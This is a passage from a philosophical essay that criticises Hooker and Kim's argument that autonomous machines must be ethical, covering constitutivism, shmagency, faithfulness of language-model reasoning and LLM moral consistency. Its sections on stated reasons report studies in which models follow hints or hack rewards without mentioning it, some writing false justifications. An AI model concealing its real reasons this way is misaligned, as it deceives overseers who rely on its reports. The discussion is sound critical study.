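These objections concern the content of the principles. Even if Hooker and Kim could repair all the principles, they would still need their guarantee that an autonomous machine can't violate them. That guarantee depends on the word "coherent". In step 2 of their argument, reasons explain an action only if they are coherent. In step 3, ethical principles are necessary conditions for that coherence.

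A man might steal a watch because he wants it and can get away with it. His reasons fail the generalization test, so step 3 implies that they are incoherent, and step 2 implies that they can't explain the theft. But they do explain it, and a detective who learned them would stop looking for a motive. Step 2 is plausible if "coherent" means "intelligible enough to explain what someone did", but then the thief's reasons are coherent and step 3 is false. If "coherent" instead means "able to pass the ethical tests", step 3 is true by definition and step 2 is false. The argument needs a single meaning of "coherent" that makes both steps true.

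Hooker and Kim's note about the nervous driver raises the same problem. They accept that she acts when she avoids the bridge, even though her fear may be irrational, because she has "a coherent explanation" for avoiding it. They add that her avoidance "may be ethical as well", unless it keeps her from carrying out obligations on the other side. If acting for coherent reasons were always ethical, they would not need this exception. Suppose she has promised to visit someone across the river but stays home because she is nervous. Her nervousness explains this as well as it explains a harmless detour, but she has done something wrong by breaking her promise.

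Hooker and Kim could reply that the thief's reasons only appear to explain the theft, because he has adopted a policy for everyone that would defeat his purpose. He would then be both for and against stealing, which can't explain why he stole. But this contradiction lies in what his reasons imply, which he may never have thought about. An accountant who overpays a supplier because she added wrongly also has inconsistent beliefs, and her sum still explains the payment. Shopkeepers lock their display cases because they expect thieves to respond to reasons, and locking them would be pointless if stealing were like hiccuping. The generalization test is also about what would happen if everyone with the thief's reasons took "the same action", so it treats theft as an action.

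Hooker and Kim define autonomy as a capacity and describe ethics as a call to exercise it. Human beings have this capacity and often fail to exercise it. So even if the argument were sound, it would show only that a machine's autonomous actions are ethical. A machine capable of such actions might also do a great deal of harm through behavior that didn't count as action.

### Bad action

Hooker and Kim's thesis is a form of constitutivism, the view that moral requirements follow from what it is to be an agent or to act. Constitutivists have long faced the objection that their view leaves no room for acting badly. Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, notes the worry that only perfect agents could then exist, so nobody could be criticised for falling short. He cites Lavin (2004), *Practical Reason and the Possibility of Error*, as one of its sources. The worry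 applies directly to Hooker and Kim, because if the thief has not acted, it is hard to see what we are blaming him for.

Korsgaard answers that bad action is defective action. In Korsgaard (2008), *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant*, an action comes from the whole person and not from some force within them, and a good action is chosen in a way that unifies the person. Unity comes in degrees. Pauer-Studer (2017), in *Korsgaard’s Constitutivism and the Possibility of Bad Action*, explains the idea with Korsgaard's example of a house. A shabby house shelters people poorly but is still a house, and someone who acts badly is likewise still an agent, though a poorly unified one.

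Pauer-Studer finds this a strange picture of evil, because people who do terrible things often plan them carefully and may be thoroughly unified. In *Defective Actions and Tyrannical Souls* (2017), Rose-Barry also concludes that Korsgaard fails to account for evil. Pauer-Studer's solution is to treat Kant's moral law as constitutive of the practice of morality, not of agency as such. On this view, someone who rejects the law altogether loses their standing as a moral agent but remains an agent.

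Under either answer, Hooker and Kim could no longer guarantee that an autonomous machine would be ethical. If they accept that bad action is defective action, an autonomous machine can act badly, and they can claim only that it will behave better the more autonomous it is. If they accept Pauer-Studer's view, a machine can be fully an agent, and choose means to its ends very well, without being moral. Hooker comes close to conceding the point in the preprint, where he compares building autonomous machines with raising children to be autonomous adults and says that some of both "will turn out to be clever scoundrels".

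### Agents and "shmagents"

The philosopher David Enoch raised a different objection to constitutivism in 2006. He grants for the sake of argument that certain standards are built into agency, so that anyone who ignores them isn't an agent. But he imagines someone who replies that he is happy to be a "shmagent", a being very similar to an agent but without the feature that brings the standards with it. Enoch relies on a comparison with chess, which Silverstein (2015) sets out in *The Shmagency Question*. The rules and aim of chess settle which move is correct, but they give you no reason to make it if the building is about to collapse and you ought to leave. Enoch argues that the standards of agency likewise have authority over you only if you have a reason to be an agent, and that they can't supply that reason themselves.

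Ferrero replies that nobody can step outside agency the way they can quit a game of chess. Every other activity takes place within agency, and a person who asks whether there is any reason to be an agent is already asking for and weighing reasons, which is what agents do. Beings that are truly indifferent to agency may exist, but they pose no philosophical challenge. If one of them uttered Enoch's objection, it would carry no more weight than if a trained parrot had recited it.

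David Velleman, another constitutivist, replied that the question is ambiguous, because either an agent or a non-agent might be asking it. Silverstein develops this reply by arguing that an agent can sensibly ask whether to stop being one, for instance before going under anaesthetic or throwing himself on a grenade. The agent can use the standards of agency to decide, even if he decides to stop. A non-agent can't sensibly ask for reasons, because only beings that can act for reasons have a use for them. Silverstein and Ferrero both accept that people stop being agents when they fall asleep, but Silverstein thinks this makes "inescapable" a misleading word for what is special about agency.

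These replies show that a shmagent is in no position to demand a justification, and they may well defeat Enoch's objection philosophically. But a machine can harm people without demanding a justification. Ferrero's parrot is harmless because it can only talk, whereas a machine could forecast markets, write software and run factories even if its plans failed both of Hooker and Kim's tests. They would call such a machine independent but not autonomous, but that wouldn't make it less dangerous. Ferrero doubts that shmagents would resemble agents for long except by coincidence, but a designer could create the resemblance deliberately by training a machine to imitate what people do.

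The point about sleep raises another difficulty for the guarantee. If an agent can stop being an agent, a machine that is autonomous today may not be autonomous after a fault or a software update. Hooker says an ethical machine would not reprogram itself to get around ethics, because doing so would be unethical. But that restrains the machine only while it remains ethical, and only from making deliberate changes.

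### Harm from reasonable mistakes

Even a machine that never lapsed could do serious harm, because both tests depend on what the agent can rationally believe, not on what happens. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a driver brakes hard to avoid a pedestrian while another car follows closely behind. The driver may brake because the cars might not collide. If they do collide and the other driver dies, the decision to brake was still ethical. The utilitarian principle works the same way.

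People judge one another this way too, and usually forgive an honest mistake. But suppose a security robot may use force against wrongdoers. It sees a woman pick up a phone from a café table, and its records wrongly list the phone as someone else's, so it grabs her arm. The robot has interfered with an ethical plan, but it had good grounds to think it was stopping a theft. Because it was not rationally constrained to believe that it was interfering with an action plan, it has not broken the principle of respecting autonomy. A human guard with the same bad information would make the mistake once, but every robot connected to those records could make it at the same time.

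## Could such a machine be built, and do present systems come close?

Hooker and Kim think an autonomous machine would be extremely hard to build, and they suggest that people may only ever manage it in limited domains such as driving or household chores. The machine would have to do three things:

1. Form its own action plans, instead of only following plans that a designer wrote.
2. Give a coherent reason for every action. This must be its true reason, stated in full generality.
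3. Test its plans against the ethical principles by running thought experiments. For this it needs beliefs about the world, and it must be able to judge whether those beliefs are rational.

For example, an autonomous ambulance would have to work out whether it was rationally constrained to believe that drivers would ignore ambulances if all ambulances misused their sirens.

The second requirement makes explainability part of what autonomy means, not just a useful safety feature. Hooker relaxes it a little in the preprint. A robot need not explain every movement of its arms, because people also drive and brush their teeth from habit, and they remain agents as long as they chose to start. The robot also need not be completely transparent, since human beings can be "exasperatingly inscrutable" and we spend our lives learning to guess one another's motives.

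### Causes, reasons and neural networks

In a note to the article, Hooker and Kim write that the output of a robot's neural network is a cause of the robot's behaviour, not a reason for it. They compare it to the nervous driver's memory of her accident when that memory makes her avoid the bridge without thinking about why. If a network switches on an ambulance's siren, its output explains why the siren came on, but it isn't a reason that anyone could put to an ethical test.

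A designer could still write a plan to use the siren whenever the network recommends it. To check that plan, the designer would have to find out what would happen if every ambulance followed the same network's recommendations, which is difficult when nobody can see what the network is responding to. An autonomous machine would need a network that outputs reasons as well as choices.

Hooker and Kim accept that human reasoning has physical causes, so the note can't mean that everything a neural network produces is merely a cause. If a network produced the sentence "I used the siren because the patient was bleeding", that could count as a reason, provided it was reasonable to explain the behaviour that way. Language models routinely produce sentences like this, so the note doesn't rule them out.

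Hooker suggests that engineers might train a neural network to "concoct reasons for its output" and then apply the ethical tests to those reasons. This works only if the reasons the network gives are the ones that govern what it does. A network driving an ambulance might turn on the siren to save time and then make up a story about a bleeding patient. The story would pass the tests, and the ambulance would go on misusing its siren.

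### Dividing the work between principles and learning

The hybrid design that Kim and colleagues proposed in 2021 is less ambitious, because the machine could be ethical without being autonomous. Ethical principles supply a test proposition for each rule, as they did for the theft of the watch. Machine learning, or some other way of observing the world, then determines whether that proposition is true. The part of the machine that makes ethically relevant decisions must consist of written rules, because the tests apply to action plans.

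They divide the work this way because a system that learns its ethics from people learns what people do, which may not be what they ought to do. Their example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that picked up racist and misogynistic language from Twitter users. In the hybrid design, people's opinions count only as facts about what people think. For example, drivers in some places pull into moving traffic without waiting for a gap, and others expect this and make room, but elsewhere it causes accidents. A self-driving car should find out which kind of place it is in, but local approval doesn't settle what it should do.

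Kim and colleagues say that generating the test propositions automatically would be fairly straightforward, except for the utilitarian principle. Judging them is harder, since a proposition about what drivers would do if every ambulance misused its siren describes a world nobody has observed. In 2022, McDonald doubted that machines could make such judgments. He said that even the most sophisticated AI systems seemed to struggle with notions like belief and rationality. He also said that imagining a world where everyone acts on the same plan went far beyond the pattern recognition neural networks were good at. He thought a future system might do it, but called this speculative.

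McDonald's doubt was reasonable in early 2022, but language models now routinely answer such questions, and even small ones can. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct how a library system should spend a limited budget. The model answered that favouring the busy branches might maximize total use, but would reduce services at the smaller branches and could widen existing disparities. This is the kind of "what if" reasoning that McDonald thought was missing, though it doesn't show that the model's answers are reliable enough for it to drive an ambulance.

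### What Olson's logic proves

The hybrid design leaves the ethical reasoning to formal logic, and Olson worked out a logic for this purpose in April 2026. It tests a maxim, which here means an action together with its purpose. One supposes that the agent wills a world where everyone acts on the maxim, supposes that she also wills to act on it herself in that world, and looks for a contradiction. Olson proves that three maxims are impermissible, using an agent called Karli:

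| Karli's maxim | Facts that people must supply | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Falsely promise to repay Jan, to get money for travel | Somebody else wants travel money. A promise brings in money only if the other person believes it. People believe promises only if nobody makes false ones. | Her promise is and is not a way to get the money. |
| Murder a rival candidate, to get a job and keep it securely | Somebody else wants to be hired over Karli. Murder secures the job only if nobody murders the murderer. | The murder is and is not a way to secure the job. |
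| Never help anyone, to have time for leisure | Everybody wants leisure. No rational agent can stay alive without help from another. | Karli is and is not alive. |

The third proof covers a case that the generalization principle misses. It relies on an extra rule that an agent must be alive to will anything. But the maxim is extreme. If Karli refused to help strangers but still looked after her family, everyone could do the same and people might well survive, so the proof wouldn't apply.

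As Olson intended, none of the supplied facts is a moral judgement, but one of them is false, since people make false promises and others still believe promises. Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional breaches, and plans to add terms like "most" and "few" to the logic, which so far has only "all" and "some".

Olson also takes the maxims as given. If someone described the murder as "Karli destroys a collection of cells", which is true, the logic might permit it. A language model could perhaps supply better facts about promising, but a machine that tested its own maxims would also have to state them honestly.

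### Are a model's stated reasons its real ones?

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This readable text looks like the deliberation that Hooker and Kim ask for. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested whether it reveals what actually produces the answer. Two models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, evidently influenced by the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%.

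The researchers then trained models on questions that included a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and rewarded them for choosing it. The models learned to choose the wrong answer more than 99% of the time, but in most settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. Some wrote a false argument for the wrong answer. If we applied an ethical test to that argument, we would be testing something that had little to do with the choice.

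These questions were short, and a model can follow a hint without mentioning it. On a long task, it probably has to write down more of what it is doing, so its written reasoning may be a better guide there.

Training can also make a model's stated reasons less honest. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, that put pressure on the model's written reasoning. The results, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), concern reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how it is graded instead of doing the task properly. Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks it carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure, the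 model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before.

The run did not test Gemini 4 Argon itself, and even at the end of it the model wrote openly about nearly two thirds of its hacks. But it is a warning about Hooker's suggestion, because engineers who reward a machine for giving respectable reasons may get those reasons without any change in behaviour. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, the announcement that accompanied the report, Dragan and Popa (2026) cite the run as an example of why Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

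People also misreport their reasons, and we still consider them agents. Hooker and Kim could therefore accept some unfaithful reasoning in a machine and still call it an agent. But they couldn't accept much of it and still guarantee that an autonomous machine would be ethical, since a machine that passes the ethical tests with a false reason may be acting on a real reason that would fail them.

### Is the moral reasoning consistent?

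If reasons must hold for everyone to whom they apply, a machine shouldn't change its verdict when somebody describes the same case in other words. Nokhiz and colleagues tested this on the language models Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B. They wrote four scenarios and, for each, three prompts in the spirit of each of three ethical theories: deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics, which judges actions by the agent's character. Human annotators and software agents running on Google's Gemini translated the models' answers to these 36 prompts into modal logic, and the researchers looked for conflicts between pairs of answers to the same scenario under the same theory.

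They report contradiction rates "up to 78%". That figure comes from a single scenario under deontology, in which someone lies to a dying mother with dementia about her husband's death. Seven of the nine pairs of answers conflicted. Across the whole study, their tables give 19 conflicts in 108 pairs, or about 18%:

| Theory | Conflicting pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | 9 of 36 | 25% |
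| Utilitarianism | 7 of 36 | 19% |
| Virtue ethics | 3 of 36 | 8% |

Nokhiz and colleagues report higher averages for the last two, 22% and about 14%, but these don't match the individual results in their tables. Llama had ten of the conflicts, GPT-OSS had five, and Mistral, the smallest model, had four.

Some of these conflicts are doubtful. In the dementia scenario, one prompt describes lying as a violation of a universal duty to tell the truth, and another describes telling the truth as putting a rule above the duty to protect a vulnerable person. Both end with the question "Is this morally correct?" They aren't just rewordings, because they concern opposite actions and emphasise different duties. In the worked example, Llama answered one prompt by saying that the right choice depends on motivations and consequences, and the other by saying that it depends on weighing honesty against harm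 and considering long-term effects. Nokhiz and colleagues count this as a conflict because the two conditions don't mean the same thing, but conditions can differ without contradicting each other, and a thoughtful person might give both answers.

Another conflict seems to come from the translation. One of Llama's answers described sending library funds to small branches as "morally justifiable", and the translation turned this into an obligation. That clashed with a later answer that favouring the busy branches could also be justifiable. The two answers are consistent if both policies are merely permissible.

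The three models are also small, so the results are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026. Nokhiz and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Bonagiri and colleagues in which then state-of-the-art models gave different answers to equivalent moral questions, but those models are now old as well. Even a perfect consistency score would be only a start, because a model could get one by approving of every convenient lie.

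### Does an agent need feelings or freedom?

Some Kantians think that no improvement in a machine's reasoning would be enough to make it a moral agent. Dieter Schönecker argued in 2022 that practical reason, the kind that guides action, cannot be artificial. In his reading of Kant, we recognise through moral feelings such as respect that the moral law binds us, and computers have no feelings. In the same volume on Kant and AI, Lisa Benossi and Sven Bernecker also denied that robots could be moral agents in Kant's sense. They focused on autonomy, which for Kant requires a free will.

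Hooker and Kim think that a machine needs only the formal properties of agency, not feelings, sympathy, loyalty or curiosity. They derive the generalization principle from what it is to act for reasons, and they point out that nothing in the derivation mentions human beings.

Schönecker's argument shows that Hooker and Kim have moved away from Kant, but they never promised to follow him on everything. Hooker calls Kant's own formula inadequate and too vague for a machine to apply. Schönecker's argument counts against them only if feelings are necessary for acting on reasons at all, and not just in Kant's system. It does raise a fair question about motivation, because a machine might work out that a lie fails the test and tell it anyway, as people do. Kant thought that respect for the moral law could move a person to obey it. The designer of Hooker and Kim's machine would have to make sure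 that the result of the test controls what the machine does.

### Goals that a designer put there

In the preprint, Hooker says that a machine can be autonomous even if a company implants its goals, just as nature and society implant goals in us. The machine would still act on coherent reasons, even if somebody had chosen them in advance. Ethics rules out fairly little, so ethical people can differ enormously in their tastes and ambitions, and designers could give a machine any "culture" or "personality" they liked.

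Wolfhart Totschnig, in *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020), understands autonomy as the capacity to choose one's own goal or principle of action. Many writers on AI risk hold that a rational machine would never change its final goal, because changing it would be a poor way to achieve it. Totschnig thinks this view relies on questionable assumptions about what goals are, and that a general AI might well revise its final goal as it came to understand the world better.

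Hooker is right that a goal can come from somebody else and still be one's own. A woman whose parents raised her to run the family farm can run it autonomously. But we say so partly because she could have thought it over and become a dentist. Totschnig would not call a machine fully autonomous unless it could reconsider its goals in this way. But such a machine might give up the goals its designers implanted, and Hooker could no longer promise that it will "strive to accomplish" them. Hooker does see a risk in the opposite case, where people's preferences change but the machine keeps working towards the old ones.

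### Would it be wrong to build one?

Ryan Tonkens argued in *A Challenge for Machine Ethics* (2009) that building a Kantian machine would violate Kant's ethics. If the machine were free and rational, Kant's ethics would forbid treating it merely as a means, yet its makers would have created it to serve their own purposes. If it weren't free, it would not be a Kantian moral agent. Tonkens concluded that machine ethicists should look for an ethical theory that permits building the machines it is meant to govern.

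Jeffrey White replied in *Autonomous Reboot* that Tonkens's challenge only seems impossible to meet. He noted that Tonkens asks for machines that are free, rational and perfectly ethical, not merely reliable. To meet it, White reinterprets traditional ethics, including Kant's, so that one account of moral agency covers both people and machines.

Hooker and Kim could reply more simply that their principle of respecting autonomy protects an agent's action plans, and a machine that doesn't exist yet has no plans to interfere with. Its makers therefore don't violate the principle. But the principle leaves out a lot, because a company that built a thousand autonomous servants who never planned to do anything but serve wouldn't violate it either. Tonkens's complaint is about this sort of case.

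Hooker thinks the owner of an autonomous machine would have duties to it. The owner may not lie to a household robot just because lying is convenient, or shut it in a closet against its will during a holiday if it has been behaving properly. Nor may the owner scrap a working robot, even one that is obsolete or sometimes defective, because destroying it is inconsistent with every plan it has. Hooker admits that this could leave people with a growing population of old machines that they can't ethically get rid of. He considers building machines that die, but doubts that anyone could make them clever enough to be autonomous but not clever enough to repair themselves. If software could qualify as autonomous, a company that deleted an old model might face the same objection.

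The owner might answer that he knows the robot is a machine and is only playing along when he talks to it. Hooker takes this seriously, since people have refused to regard other human beings as agents because of their race or religion. The philosopher Alan Gewirth argued that such a refusal is irrational, but Hooker isn't certain that the argument extends beyond humans. He settles for the weaker claim that people who choose to interact with machines as agents are rationally committed to regarding them as agents. But this implies that a warehouse manager who only sends his robots numerical commands owes them nothing, while a family that chats with an identical robot at home would be wrong to throw it away.

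Kim later took a different approach. In *Should Robots Have Rights or Rites?* (2023), he and Alan Strudler draw on Confucian ethics to argue that people should treat robots as participants in rites, which are shared practices in which each participant has a role. They worry that rights would set robots and people against each other. They also argue that people who make robots in their own image and then treat them badly degrade themselves. A family could follow this advice without knowing whether the robot's stated reasons were its real ones.
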